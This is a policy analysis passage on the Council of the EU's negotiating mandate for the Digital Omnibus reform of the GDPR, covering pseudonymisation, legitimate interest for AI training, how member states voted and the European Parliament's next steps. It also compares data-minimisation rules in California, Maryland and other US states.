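EU governments negotiate in the Council of the EU, and most of those with an early position were wary of the reform. Agence Europe's *Germany is only member country determined to see European Commission reopen GDPR* describes a list of nine governments' views, in which only Germany favoured completely reopening the GDPR.

Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026. Its February draft dropped the new definition of personal data and the Commission's proposed power to set rules on pseudonymisation. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed both deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second draft, dated 15 April, also dropped the article on AI and legitimate interest, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, although the data protection authorities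 had supported the article in February on condition that it included safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026).

Businesses then complained that little of the reform was left. The Swedish business federation's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* called the Council's approach a step in completely the wrong direction. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that much of what remained had moved into explanatory passages and future EDPB guidance, which do not bind companies as an article of law does.

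The Council had planned to agree its position at the end of June. It took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to the Czech association AAVIT, which had campaigned for a delay. Ireland took over the presidency in July, and its draft of 2 October brought back legitimate interest for AI. Ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it. On 21 October they agreed on a revised text with stronger protection for trade secrets, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026).

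Duffy attributes the reversal to lobbying by large technology companies. The evidence includes an email from March in which a Meta lobbyist asked a Danish official about the Council's plans to withdraw some of the Commission's proposals. Duffy also finds many of the industry's arguments in the final text. This evidence shows that the companies sought influence and got much of what they wanted, but not that their lobbying decided the outcome. Several governments, including Poland, Sweden and Denmark, had also been pressing for further changes.

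### The mandate of 21 October

The agreed text is a negotiating mandate, not a law. It leaves the definition of personal data unchanged, but a new Article 25a sets out when pseudonymised data stop being personal for a recipient. According to Cornelißen, they would stop being personal when the recipient cannot identify the people concerned. If that recipient passes the data to someone who can, the GDPR would apply again. A processor, such as the hospital's cloud provider, would always remain covered, even if it sees only lists of numbers.

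Article 88bis, the Council's version of Article 88c, would let companies process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interest, without needing consent. Many already rely on this basis, and the EDPB accepted in 2024 that they can if they pass its three-step test. Under the Council's mandate, safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis.

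The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this article would automatically put a company's interest above people's rights, even for data entered decades ago by people who never became its customers. Schrems, who founded the group, calls this "digital expropriation". Cornelißen, by contrast, writes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because the article refers to the existing provision that requires it. If Cornelißen is right, the article would mainly confirm current practice. Unless the final wording rules out noyb's reading, the courts would have to choose between the two.

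Both readings leave people with the right to object, which noyb describes as an opt-out in specific cases. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a finished model, so an objection may come too late to help. Data minimisation would continue to apply in any case, because the Presidency's February draft amended the purpose limitation rule in Article 5 but not the minimisation rule in the same article. A company with a legitimate interest in training a chatbot would therefore still have to justify the amount of personal data it used.

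The mandate keeps a narrow exception for sensitive data. Such data may be in the training set only incidentally, and a company that finds any must delete them. If that is not technically possible, it must keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Under the February draft, removal might take disproportionate effort if, for example, a company would have to re-engineer a model that has memorised the data. That draft also explained that the exception does not cover sensitive data needed for the purpose itself. A hospital training a model on diagnoses would have to use one of the existing exceptions.

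A company's duty to delete data depends on what it finds. Filters can catch a named diagnosis, but they will miss a patient's remark about giving up sushi and wine until March, which suggests pregnancy. Keeping memorised data out of a model's answers also offers little protection against someone who has obtained its weights, like the attacker A-Model in Staab and colleagues' survey.

### How Germany voted

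Accounts of Germany's role seem to conflict. noyb writes that the Council approved the AI rule with Germany's support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate.

Germany probably supported easier AI training but opposed the package as a whole. It considered the protection of trade secrets too weak, according to Cornelißen, and wanted the Commission to study the effects of changing the cookie rules first. It had also proposed exempting some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR. Observers considered this unrealistic, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

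Austria had rejected an earlier compromise on 8 October as not ambitious enough. Its objections, set out in APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), concerned trade secrets, cloud services and access to non-personal data. Estonia may have voted no for the opposite reason. Estonia, Latvia and Bulgaria had objected to the AI rule because the GDPR is meant to treat all technologies alike. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Latvia made the same point about the exception for sensitive data, warning that special rules for one technology could fragment the law.

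### What happens next in Parliament

The European Parliament must adopt its own position before talks with the Council can start, and it expects to do so in February 2027. Its two lead negotiators disagree on the basic direction. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, told a consumer group's event that there could be no compromises on data protection, and doubted that weakening fundamental rights would make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Ströbele Romero reports that the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments in early October.

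Spain has suggested a compromise that is closer to data minimisation than either position. Companies would still have to justify any use of real data for AI training, and they would have to anonymise the data they use. This would make developers first consider whether other data would do. The rule's value would depend on how strictly regulators defined anonymisation.

### California, Maryland and other US states

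Several US states have their own minimisation rules, with different tests for necessity. In California, a business's use of personal information must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose it was collected for, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. The state's regulations also take into account consumers' reasonable expectations, the minimum information needed, the possible harm and any safeguards.

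California has enforced these rules against excessive collection and unexpected use. In March 2025 its privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because the carmaker demanded more information than it needed from people who wanted to opt out of the sale of their data. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the state's attorney general accused it of, among other things, sharing the titles of articles people had read with advertisers. The title of a guide for people newly diagnosed with a disease suggests that the reader has it, so this was a leak by inference, much like the one in *OT*.

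Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has covered data processing since April 2026, allows a company to collect only the data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested. The company may process sensitive data, such as health information and ethnic origin, only when strictly necessary for that product or service, and may not sell it at all.

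Suppose a fitness app company wants to use its customers' heart rates to train a model that predicts who will buy vitamins. In California, the company could disclose this purpose and argue that customers would expect it, though the argument might fail. In Maryland, it would have to show that the training was strictly necessary for the fitness service, which seems impossible. This requirement applies even if customers consent. Maryland's rule also leaves less room for useful secondary purposes, such as improving a different health product.

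Newer rules deal with AI training more directly. California regulations that took effect in January 2026 require businesses that train certain automated decision systems on personal information to complete a risk assessment that identifies the minimum information needed. Connecticut's amended law, in force since July 2026, requires companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Under that law, what counts as necessary still depends on the purposes a company discloses, so a company that describes its purposes broadly has more freedom than in Maryland.

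These state laws generally exempt patient records that fall under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA has its own "minimum necessary" rule, with an exception for disclosures to health professionals treating the patient. An American hospital that sent records to a cloud provider to train a model would therefore usually have to follow that rule instead of California's or Maryland's.
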